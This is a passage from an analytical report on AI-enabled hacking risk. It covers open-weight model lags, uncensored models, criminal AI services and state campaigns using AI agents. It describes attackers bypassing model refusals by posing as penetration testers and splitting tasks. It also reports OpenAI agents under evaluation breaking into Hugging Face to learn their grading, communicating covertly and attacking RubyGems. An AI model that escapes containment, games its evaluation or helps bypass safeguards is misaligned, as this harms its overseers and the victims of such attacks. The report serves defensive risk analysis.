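The AI itself might also never need to spread to other computers. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, argue that the main bottleneck for the most damaging worms is finding an "elite exploit", rather than copying. Such an exploit works on widely used software, gives the attacker extensive control and needs no mistake by the user. The leaked exploit behind WannaCry and NotPetya was of this quality, and both worms appeared within two months of the leak. Someone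 could use an AI at home to write such an exploit, then put it in an ordinary worm with no model inside, so the size objection would not apply.

In a survey for the research organisation GovAI, Halstead and Righetti asked cybersecurity experts and forecasters to suppose that AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop an elite exploit in three months. Each round had 17 to 21 participants. Under that assumption, the median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion in damage during 2026 roughly tripled. Expected yearly damage from such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. Halstead and Righetti estimate that a worst-case version of WannaCry or NotPetya would cause around $100 billion in damage, about 0.1% of world output. This would be a disaster for many companies and hospitals, but it is hundreds of times smaller than the devastation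 in Bostrom's argument.

The median expert expected AI to provide that much help in 2031, and the median forecaster in 2029. Both groups answered before Mythos, and Halstead and Righetti now consider the dates conservative. They could not rule out that a Mythos-level open-weight model without safeguards would already provide that much help. GLM-5.3 has since come close to Mythos Preview in Anthropic's exploit tests, but nobody has tested how many moderately skilled hackers could use it to produce an elite exploit.

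### Nobody fought back

None of these experiments had defenders who responded. The Toronto network kept ordinary logs, but its machines had no security software, and there were no staff to clean them. Palisade's servers had no defensive layers either. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and expected even a medium level of monitoring to make the results far less frightening.

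A spreading agent would be noticeable because it scans the network, moves very large files and starts model servers on machines that never had them. Companies that work with AI do some of this every day, so it would stand out less there than in a hospital. The Toronto researchers also left out anything designed to hide their worm, which a criminal would include. Detection would hinder the worm's spread and concealment would help it, but no experiment has measured which matters more.

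The Toronto figures allow a rough estimate of how fast defenders would have to clean infected machines. Growing from one machine to about 21 in a week means doubling every 38 hours on average. In the simple epidemic model used for Slammer, an outbreak with that doubling time dies out if defenders clean infected machines within about 55 hours on average. Growth was probably faster at the start, when there were more easy targets, so the real limit would be shorter.

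A competent security team can do far more in two days than in the 12 seconds that Slammer allowed, but only if it knows that something is wrong. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days before companies detect an intrusion. At the Toronto worm's average pace, the number of copies would double more than six times in 10 days, so one copy could become about 80 if there were that many machines to infect.

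Guan and colleagues point out that surviving copies can break into a cleaned machine again, as happened at Purdue in 1988. Staying in place is the least tested of the five stages. Palisade stopped its chain after three copies, while the last one was still working, and nobody tried to remove the Toronto worm during its seven-day run.

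## How fast and how widely strong capabilities spread

The Toronto worm ran on an open-weight model from the previous year. Newer open-weight models are stronger, and what they will be able to do in six months depends largely on what closed models can do today. The capability lag is the number of months an open-weight model takes to match a closed model's test results.

### How to calculate a lag

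Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on one scale. For an open-weight model with score s, the calculation is

lag = (date the weights became public) − (first date a closed model scored s or more)

Raschka counts only closed models that the public could use. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September 2026, and Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, a lag of 64 days. By 3 December no open-weight model had beaten Kimi, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

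The lag of the best open-weight model grows by a day every day until a better one comes out. If developers released a new open-weight model every three months, each two months behind on release, the lag would grow from two months to five before each new release and average three and a half. Measuring only on release days would give the lowest figure, two months.

Researchers also measure the gap in scores. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier since January by an average of four months, or 8 points on its general index of many tests. Its previous estimate, from October 2025, was three months and 7 points. The frontier had been rising by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take about seven months. The measured lag can be shorter because the frontier moves in jumps. A big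 new closed model widens the score gap at once, but it doesn't change the date on which an older closed model first reached the open-weight model's score.

Small errors in the scores can cause large errors in the lag. In Epoch's May figures, the open-weight Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was five months older, scored 153.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5, more than eight months older, scored 150.0. If Kimi's score had been two points lower, GPT-5 would have matched it and the lag would have been over eight months. A score that low is within Epoch's margin of error for Kimi, which ran from 148.4 to 159.3.

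### Estimates for hacking

UK AISI published its first estimate in July 2026, using two kinds of test. The first kind was a set of 70 short tasks in skills such as finding flaws and breaking encryption. Eighteen were suitable for a technical person with little security knowledge, and only eight required an expert with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. At all four difficulty levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

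The second test was the 32-step attack on a simulated company network, with ten runs per model. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which puts it nearly seven months behind. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that wasn't at the frontier when it was released. UK AISI's estimate of a 4 to 7 month lag combines the two results for GLM-5.2. UK AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 had found a lag of 6 to 10 months.

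UK AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. But an agent released to act by itself would need both hacking skills and the ability to follow a long plan, so the longer lag probably fits this scenario better. UK AISI made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so it may have slightly overestimated how far behind they were.

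A follow-up, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), used three new networks with stronger security. Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5, though neither model completed the hardest network. Mythos 5 dates from June and Kimi's weights came out in November, so Kimi was about five months behind, and the institute concluded that the gap had stayed roughly the same. On Raschka's general index, Kimi was only two months behind when its weights came out.

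Other groups find a similar lag in hacking. Barry at Epoch AI estimates 6 to 7 months, based on GLM-5.3's score on an index of hacking tests. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research instead used 291 tasks to measure how long the tasks a model can complete would take a human expert. Since 2024 that length has doubled every 5.7 months for the best models. Open-weight models were about 5.7 months behind the best closed models, so they could handle tasks about half as long.

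CAISI estimates the difficulty of every task along with the ability of every model, so it can compare models that took partly different tests. On its scale, a model that leads another by 400 points has ten times the odds of solving a task, so if the weaker model solves a task half the time, the stronger one solves it 91% of the time. In July 2026, CAISI placed GLM-5.2 four months behind in hacking, level with Opus 4.6, and six months behind in general ability, level with GPT-5.2.

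### One model, six different lags

Several groups measured GLM-5.2 soon after its release in June 2026, and their results show how much the choice of test matters. The table includes the government tests, Z.ai's own claim, and a figure from *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a web page that tracks 324 open models.

| Tester and subject | Closed model with similar results | Months before GLM-5.2 |
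|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, coding | Between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | 2 or less |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?*, general index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| UK AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 |
| CAISI, hacking | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| CAISI, general ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| UK AISI, simulated network | Opus 4.5 | Nearly 7 |

Some of this variation is real, because a model can be closer to the frontier in one skill than in another. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months for reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture, a skill that presumably few developers train for.

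Public tests also make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than private tests do. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 tests and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on the public ones but 8 to 10 months on the private ones. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show the same pattern in programming. On a well-known public test, GLM-5.2 solved 75% of the problems and GPT-5.5 solved 81%. On a private test that CAISI wrote, they scored 42% and 78%. Answers to public tests can end up in the training data, and developers can train for the type of question. Closed models can benefit from this too, so the difference suggests that it helps open-weight models more. The private tests may also be harder, which leaves more room for a gap to show. On one of CAISI's mathematics tests, for example, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%, which is too close to the maximum to measure a lag.

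The lag also depends on which closed models are counted. Raschka leaves out models that the public can't use and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Including those models would lengthen the lag. The longer lag is the relevant one for defenders who get early access to a restricted model, since their time to prepare starts when they get access.

### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

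Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in early April 2026. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and published the weights two weeks later. According to Axios, only selected security partners could use the model when it was announced. The two models did about equally well in Anthropic's exploit tests. The lag was a little over four months to the announcement and nearly five to the release of the weights. The second figure matters more for this risk because nobody outside Z.ai could remove the safeguards until the weights were public.

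This case matters because Mythos Preview was such a large advance. In July, UK AISI had warned that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the advances that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made that spring. An open-weight model repeated them within five months, at least in exploit building. This shows that a laboratory did not have to be among the richest to reach this level in 2026.

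The five-month gap between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 doesn't show that the next advance will take five months to spread. People discuss this pair because the two models matched. A comparison with Kimi K3 or DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which scored close to zero on the same test, would have suggested that open-weight models were far behind Mythos Preview. Z.ai had also trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities, so its score is weak evidence of how fast other dangerous skills spread.

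*How far behind is open-source AI?* gives lags for individual pairs that range from 2.2 months, for DeepSeek's V4-Pro, to 9.8 months, for its V3 of December 2024. DeepSeek released R1 a month after V3, and Raschka puts R1's lag at 130 days, a little over four months. The figures for V3 and R1 come from different indexes, but they suggest that one release can cut the lag by half.

### What it costs to run

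UK AISI also compared what the models cost. The table shows the price of one 100-million-token attempt at the simulated network and the average price of a short task that both models in a pair always solved.

| Models compared | One network attempt | One short task |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | $6.12 |
| Opus 4.5 | $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |

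These are the developers' advertised prices, and running the open-weight models elsewhere may cost more or less. The $46 also did not buy a complete attack, because GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32 and then got stuck. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, but the extra runs would not help if it got stuck at the same point each time.

Spending more on tokens can sometimes make up for using a weaker model. Lyptus found that GPT-5.3-Codex could handle 3.1-hour tasks with two million tokens and 10.5-hour tasks with ten million. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every 5.7 months, that improvement equals ten months of progress, which is more than most estimates of how far open-weight models lag. Nobody has shown that open-weight models gain as much from a larger budget, but their low prices make larger budgets more affordable.

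The newest open-weight models cost more. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. 송 (2026), in *키미 K3.1 프로, 오푸스 5.5보다 작업당 비용 2.8배 저렴*, gives an average cost of $2.11 per test task, though the model is slower than Opus 5.5 and writes longer answers. Harder jobs cost far more. Ament and colleagues spent roughly $1,000 on each working Firefox exploit they built with GLM-5.3.

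These prices are for models that somebody else runs. Someone who wants complete privacy needs their own hardware or rented processors. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, its weights fill 1.4 terabytes, which takes at least 18 processors with 80 GB of memory each. Air and colleagues quote a rental price of $1 to $2 an hour per processor, so 18 would cost $18 to $36 an hour, or up to about $26,000 a month. GLM-5.3 would fit on five such processors for $5 to $10 an hour. Both models would need somewhat more in practice.

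### Who can have one

The number of people who could release an AI without safeguards depends on which of three groups one counts.

**People who can train a frontier model.** This is by far the smallest group, and its members don't have to wait for anyone to publish weights. The newsletter Interconnects counts four substantial providers of closed models. Training costs hundreds of millions of dollars and takes a huge number of chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. A few other states and large companies could probably join the group if they were willing to spend enough.

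Most companies, many criminal groups and quite a few individuals can afford to run a large model. Nobody has counted how many of them also have the skill to set up the processors and the software that turns the model into an agent. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes describing possible attackers by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field they want to attack, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Low rental prices remove only the obstacle of money, although a capable model may help with some of the others.

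This group should grow as smaller models improve. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier models' results on general tests within a year. If this also held for hacking, someone with a gaming computer could run a model that hacks as well as Mythos Preview by about April 2027. It may take longer, because Zhou and Freeman found that small models still make mistakes on tasks with many consecutive steps.

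**People who can rent or download a ready-made unrestricted model** don't need to know how to remove safeguards. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) found a commercial service that sells access to such a model for $0.20 per million input tokens. It also found 110 projects that connect unrestricted models to the messaging app Telegram, where using one takes no more skill than sending a message. Anyone with an internet connection and a little money could therefore belong to this group, though most of the models available to them are much weaker than GLM-5.3.

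The largest group of people with access to a model is not necessarily the most dangerous. In the formula for the chance of at least one catastrophe, each group has its own N, the number of people, and its own p, the chance that each person causes a catastrophe. As an invented example, suppose a million people have a weak model and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe, while 1,000 people have a strong model and each has a one-in-100,000 chance. The first group adds a risk of about 0.1% and the second about 1%.

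### Counting models on Hugging Face

The best-known figure for the third group comes from Stokel-Walker (2026), who reported in the Transformer article *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the site hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored" in July 2026. A version of GLM-5.3 was among the altered models on the site in November. Its creator reports that it still refuses 7.5% of harmful requests.

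Many entries in a count of models without safeguards are copies. Between January 2024 and March 2026, 10a Labs found 3,471 original models without safeguards and 8,164 compressed versions of them, repackaged by other people to run on ordinary computers. The copies don't add new abilities, but they make a model easier to use and harder to get rid of. A free tool released in late 2025 made it much easier to remove safeguards, and the number of new original models rose from about 89 a month to about 338.

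Most of the models are also much weaker than the ones in the hacking tests. Models with 3 to 8 billion parameters are the most common, making up 41% of entries in the 10a Labs data. GLM-5.3 is roughly a hundred times larger. One altered copy of a frontier-level model would probably matter more for this scenario than thousands of small ones.

The total depends heavily on how researchers search. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 11,598 models without safeguards among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face, well over a year before Transformer's smaller count. Uploaders choose the tags for their models, so a search by tag misses altered models that lack them and can include models that still refuse many requests.

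Downloads are not a good measure of users either, because one person or automated system can download a model many times. *The ATOM Report* (2026) counts over 3 billion downloads for about 1,500 open models, surely far more than the number of people who run one themselves. The models in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* averaged 15,461 downloads, but only about 8% had more than 10,000, so a few popular models account for most of the total.

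Finally, the number of models is weak evidence of what people want them for. Researchers, novelists and security professionals have reasons to dislike refusals. 10a Labs looked at 1,643 published programs that use models without safeguards and classified 25% as explicitly malicious. The other 75% could serve harmless or harmful purposes. The malicious programs were for things like fraud and hacking, and few people who commit fraud want to kill millions of people.

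### Why the leaders can stay ahead

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why falling costs need not eventually put everyone on the same level. Better chips and training methods make it cheaper to train a model to any given level. This has an access effect, because more people can afford that level, and a performance effect, because everyone gets a better model for the same money. The developers with the most money can therefore keep reaching new abilities first, even while older ones spread.

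Suppose that a certain ability costs $100 million to train today and that efficiency triples every year. After four years it costs about $1.2 million, which thousands of companies could pay. But a developer that still spends $100 million now gets 81 times as much effective computing power as before. If a leader always spends B and a follower always spends b, and efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, the follower reaches the leader's current level after

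log(B/b) / log(g) years

If the leader spends 100 times as much and g is 3, the lag is 4.2 years. It stays the same as long as neither side changes its spending.

The measured lags are much shorter than this. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a closed model that xAI released in July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ calculations to train. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, took about 6 × 10²⁴, roughly 86 times fewer, and scored slightly higher on Epoch's general index. The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, and xAI may have used its computing power inefficiently. Still, a gap of six months instead of about four years suggests that followers benefit from more than general gains in efficiency. They can read published research, hire people who know what worked, and train their models on closed models' answers.

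Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that the developers that spend the most will usually discover dangerous abilities first. They want these developers to test for such abilities and share the results, so that governments can prepare defences before the abilities spread. UK AISI likewise describes the lag as preparation time for defenders. This supports LeCun's view that the good AIs will be smarter, provided the best-funded developers are well-intentioned and defenders get to use their models.

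A lead in capability is less useful once a weaker model is good enough to do the harm. If an older model can design a working weapon, a better model in someone else's hands helps only if it can find a defence and people can put that defence in place in time.

A four-month lag also leaves a larger gap in ability when progress is faster. According to Bogaart and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch's general index in November 2026. The highest score in April had been about 159. If the two figures are comparable, the top score rose more in seven months than it used to rise in a year, and the same lag now covers nearly twice the difference in ability. Defenders with the newest closed models would have a bigger advantage over attackers with open-weight ones. But the attackers' models would also be improving nearly twice as fast, while hospitals and small companies would still take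 just as long to install patches.

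## What criminals and states have been seen doing

Reports of real cases show what some people have done, whereas tests and price lists show what people could do with a capable AI that does not refuse. Most of these reports come from security companies, which sell protection against the attacks they describe. The rest come from AI developers, government agencies and journalists.

### Services sold to criminals

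WormGPT, the best-known early product, appeared on a hacking forum in 2023. The security company SlashNext reported that July that the seller claimed to have built it on GPT-J, the open model that Yannic Kilcher used for GPT-4chan. SlashNext asked it for an email that would pressure an account manager into paying a false invoice, and WormGPT wrote a persuasive one. According to Global Initiative, which researches organised crime, WormGPT and a similar product called WolfGPT could also produce malicious scripts and tools for stealing passwords. GPT-J has 6 billion parameters, less than a hundredth as many as GLM-5.3, and WormGPT was far too weak to run an attack by itself.

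In August 2026 the security company Sophos found an advertisement for a newer service, Luciferus, on a forum called Exploit. Subscriptions cost $35, $55 or $75 a month, and buyers could also order a private model trained on their own data (Markovic, *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum*, 2026). The seller claimed to have its own model with 120 billion parameters. Sophos could not confirm this and thinks, with low confidence, that Luciferus runs on Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models. This is more plausible than a forum seller training a large model from scratch.

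Sophos asked the cheapest version of Luciferus for a simple remote access trojan, a program that lets an intruder control somebody else's computer. Luciferus replied with source code and an explanation in Russian. Sophos did not run the code, so the test shows that Luciferus complies with such a request but not that its code works. Intruders can also download programs of this kind for free. Sophos' *Devil’s advocate?* warns that such services lower the technical barrier to cybercrime, which is probably true for people who could not set up an altered model themselves. Anyone slightly more capable can download one from Hugging Face for free.

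Kriminal.ai was sold under a similar description, but SecureWorld reported in August 2026 that the security company ThreatDown had found it reselling access to Grok, xAI's closed model. xAI can cut off a product like this, whereas Alibaba can't switch off a copy of Qwen. Customers of either service have less privacy than they would running a model on their own machine, because they send their criminal plans to a server where the seller can read them and the police might one day seize them.

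There is some evidence that AI helps criminals who have little skill. In 2024 a group called FunkSec briefly became the most prolific ransomware group in the world, though its members were apparently not very proficient. The security company Check Point found that AI had written much of the group's code, but nobody knows how much of FunkSec's success was due to AI.

### Espionage through a closed model

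In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into a small number of them. Its operators chose the targets and built the software that ran Claude as an agent. Claude then mapped the networks, looked for vulnerabilities, wrote exploits, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data.

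Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at only four to six important decisions in each campaign. Anthropic is the only source for these figures. People were still needed to make the choices that everything else depended on and to check Claude's results, because it sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as secret.

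The operators got around Claude's refusal training by pretending to work for a security company testing its clients' defences, and by splitting the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. A similar story worked on GLM-5.3 in most of Anthropic's later tests. Monitoring worked better than the refusals did. Anthropic noticed the activity in September, closed the accounts and warned the victims.

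Hackers still used false stories to get past safeguards in 2026. CrowdStrike, an American security company, studied four hacking groups that used AI models, mostly versions of Claude but also DeepSeek, between May and August. All four got past the safeguards, often by describing the job as authorised security testing, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), a summary of a WIRED report. One group broke into at least 15 organisations in an attack on Argentine health care. These cases are evidence against Anthropic's finding that none of its techniques worked on safeguarded Claude models, although the groups may have used older versions or better stories.

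The groups let their agents run for fairly long periods without supervision. Two had sophisticated software for guiding the models. The other two showed less technical skill but still broke into several targets. CrowdStrike expects low-skilled hackers to become much more dangerous within 12 months, as Geller reports in *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (2026).

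### ARTEX and the attacks of autumn 2026

A penetration test is a break-in that the owner of a network orders to find its weak points. In July 2026 a Chinese security engineer published ARTEX, a free program that uses a team of AI agents to carry out such a test, from scanning the network to copying out data. It contains no model, so users connect it to whichever open-weight or closed model they like. The engineer said ARTEX was for authorised testing, and withdrew it on 8 October after criminals had used it. But in November the FBI warned in its *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) that copies, modified versions and a commercial edition were still spreading.

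Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes one of these campaigns to Storm-0940, Microsoft's name for a group aligned with the Chinese state. The group has stolen data since 2021 and had begun using ARTEX by September 2026.

In its first reported effort in October, Storm-0940 tried passwords on 327 accounts at eight organisations over four days. It failed more than 151,000 times and never got in, according to IntelFusions' *China-aligned hackers used AI agents in ConnectWise breach* (2026). Automatic lockouts, an old and simple defence, accounted for nearly 98% of the activity, according to Greig's *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (2026).

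The next day the group found a better way in through ConnectWise, an IT company. ConnectWise runs a backup service for Microsoft 365 data, to which customers had already given broad access to their accounts. Using stolen credentials for the service, ARTEX tried to enter more than 2,250 tenants, which are organisations' separate areas in Microsoft's cloud. In some tenants the agents explored the user directory, changed privileged roles and added credentials so they could return later, according to Kapko (2026), in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*. The agents used no new exploit, and people set their goals and presumably supplied the servers.

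Microsoft's figure of 2,250 tenants counts attempts, although the FBI wrote that the compromise "enabled access" to that many. Microsoft did not disclose how many attempts succeeded. Burke (2026), in *China State-Aligned Group Storm-0940 Used Agentic AI*, quotes an analyst at the security company Huntress, which saw sign-in activity at more than 1,000 tenants and apparent success at more than 300. Some of those successes gave no access because the tenant did not have the backup application installed.

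Microsoft also stressed the pace of 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute, but this is weak evidence of what AI adds, because an ordinary script can try passwords that fast. Microsoft gave the same figure for the peak of the failed password campaign, which averaged about 26 attempts a minute. More impressively, in several cases the group went from first targeting an organisation to holding privileged access in less than three hours. ConnectWise shut the service down two days after the attack began, which is fairly quick for a company but much too slow to stop an intrusion that takes three hours.

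In a second campaign, a China-linked group ran ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model, according to CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026). The group targeted more than 200 organisations, and CrowdStrike confirmed activity inside nine of them, according to The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026). That is under 5% of the targets, though some victims may not know yet that they were breached. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) reports that the group broke into the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries and an interior ministry in the Middle East.

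In this campaign one person directed a hierarchy of agents. The agents shared what they had learned, tried another route when blocked, and avoided computers with security monitoring. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) reports that they used about 1.4 billion input tokens on planning alone in a single intrusion. At the rates UK AISI calculated for its simulated network, that planning would have cost about $17 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro or $640 with GLM-5.2. Either amount is trivial for an intelligence service and affordable for most criminals.

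The agents' avoidance of monitored computers is also some evidence of how much ordinary defences help, which the laboratory tests left open. The FBI lists several cases in which existing security software blocked ARTEX agents from reaching a network's most important machines. It also describes the agents' traffic as noisy enough to set off alarms, though alarms are of little use to an organisation where nobody responds for several hours.

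Criminals also used ARTEX to make money. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) describes data thefts from financial institutions, which the FBI says affected about 67,000 people. The security company Zscaler examined the workspace of the Chinese-speaking operator, who had DeepSeek make a first pass at each target and then told GLM to look for gaps in DeepSeek's work. IntelFusions reports that the operator also had workspaces for Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Grok. A refusal from one model does little to stop someone who works this way, because they can give that part of the job to another.

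Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six other groups that have abused the tool, including Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet, which Microsoft considers North Korean. They used it to speed up work they already did, such as scanning networks and attacking websites. CrowdStrike's head of intelligence told SiliconANGLE that the company had tracked about 26 attackers using agents in the previous 30 days, more than in the whole year before that. A real increase is very likely, given so many independent reports of ARTEX within two months, though part of the rise may come from CrowdStrike looking harder.

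Agents also save attackers a lot of time in ransomware attacks. Unit 42, the investigation team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, handled a case in which one person and a set of agents went from the first scan to extortion in under ten hours. Unit 42 estimates that a human crew needs about two weeks, according to Business of Tech's *The Intruder Left A Report* (2026). The attacker left the victim an 80-page security audit of the break-in. One case cannot establish a typical speed, especially since investigators are more likely to talk about remarkable cases.

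### Hundreds of agents inside Hugging Face

The largest group of agents known to have attacked a live system belonged to OpenAI, and nobody had told them to attack. OpenAI was evaluating the agents when hundreds of them got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to find out how OpenAI was grading them. The Hacker News' *Penetration Testing* notes that OpenAI disclosed the intrusion in July 2026. Other OpenAI agents under evaluation had used an old wiki to communicate with one another despite restrictions. Some had attacked RubyGems, a library of shared software, and tried to upload malicious programs to it.

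People disagree about what went wrong. Many AI safety researchers saw an alignment crisis, because the agents pursued a goal in a way their developer had not wanted. They expect more capable agents that learn to hide their reasoning to do this more often and cause more damage. Many security professionals instead blamed negligence by the company, which had skipped basic precautions.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) take a position between the two in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They think known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the break-in, but will need much more investment to keep up with better agents. They reject the idea that a rogue agent is catastrophic in itself, and want defences against specific dangers, most urgently hacking, because agents can do it without people. They also find it encouraging that the problem became public while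 agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. They admit they were too confident in their earlier writing that companies would take basic precautions.

Their position is persuasive for accidents at AI companies but less reassuring about deliberate release. Better control methods and legal liability work on a developer that wants to keep its agents contained, but someone who releases an agent to do damage doesn't want to contain it. The OpenAI agents' poor concealment is not very reassuring either, since a malicious operator could tell agents to hide and could choose a target that few people are watching. Such an operator's big disadvantage would be computing power, because running hundreds of frontier agents at once takes far more than most people can afford.

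### Why private models hardly appear in the record

None of these attacks clearly involved a model that somebody had downloaded, stripped of its safeguards and run on their own hardware. Several involved DeepSeek, whose weights are public, but attackers can also use DeepSeek through its developer's service or another company's. The attackers may not have needed to remove any safeguards. The FBI found that the cheap DeepSeek Flash models were the most popular choice for ARTEX, partly because they did not appear to refuse when users described the work as penetration testing.

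Private models may also be missing from the record because investigators would rarely recognise one. No developer sees the requests sent to a private model, so the only records of them are on the attacker's own machines. The victim sees scans, logins and commands, which look much the same whether a person, Claude or an altered copy of GLM-5.3 produced them.

Investigators often know which model an attacker used only because the attacker was careless, so their reports would leave out more careful groups. All four groups that used Claude and DeepSeek between May and August had left their servers open to anyone. Vapor Panda's control server sometimes exposed the agents' transcripts. In June 2026 the security company Hunt.io found 13 servers in Hong Kong with logs from a campaign against governments and financial companies, according to SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated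 cyberattacks* (2026). The logs showed the attackers had used Claude Code and DeepSeek's V4-Pro to rework exploits and write phishing pages.

The resulting bias could be large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals carry out 100 attacks with closed models and 100 with private ones. Developers catch half of the first group by monitoring accounts, and investigators find an open server in 5% of all cases. The public record would then contain about 53 attacks with closed models and 5 with private ones. Any similar difference in detection would make private models look rare.

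By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control pages visible on the internet. The FBI thinks the total is probably much higher, because pages behind a firewall don't show up in such a search. Some of the 1,600 must belong to honest testers, but nobody knows how many.

Identifying the attacker is a separate problem from identifying the model. Analysts usually connect attacks through the attacker's habits, such as custom-made programs, familiar servers, language mistakes and working hours. When many groups use the same free program with the same few models, much of their activity looks alike, and an agent that works through nights and weekends does not reveal its operator's time zone. With closed models, stolen accounts make identification harder still because they point to the wrong person. In early 2025, a user of the site BreachForums claimed to have 20 million ChatGPT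 accounts for sale.

Microsoft linked Storm-0940 to the ConnectWise attack because internet addresses that ConnectWise published matched ones from the failed password campaign. This is good evidence that the same attacker was behind both, but it doesn't show who that attacker works for. ConnectWise's chief executive said only that "it appears" a group aligned with the Chinese state was responsible, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese-linked hackers compromise ConnectWise, target hundreds in global attack, Microsoft says* (2026). Companies can also have different names for the same attackers, so adding Microsoft's list of groups to CrowdStrike's may count some twice.

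The attackers in these cases wanted money or information, so they had to stay in contact with their agents and collect what the agents stole. That contact left servers, logs and addresses for investigators to find. Someone who only wanted to cause damage could start an agent on a rented or stolen machine and never connect to it again.

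## Attack and defence after strong models became downloadable in 2026

Since late August 2026 anyone has been able to download GLM-5.3, including people who only want to cause damage. The months since then amount to an experiment without a control, because nobody can observe the same months without the model.

### The defenders' head start

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April but did not release it to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to about 50 organisations whose software much of the internet depends on, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had a similar model. By 22 May, they and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single Firefox release, over ten times as many as it had found two releases earlier with Claude Opus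 4.6. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the increase to better models and to better methods of steering them and filtering out false reports.

Repairs went much more slowly. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, where the model flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and found that 91% were real but only 62% were serious. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75. A serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, counted reported flaws of every severity and found that maintainers had fixed 97 out of 1,596.

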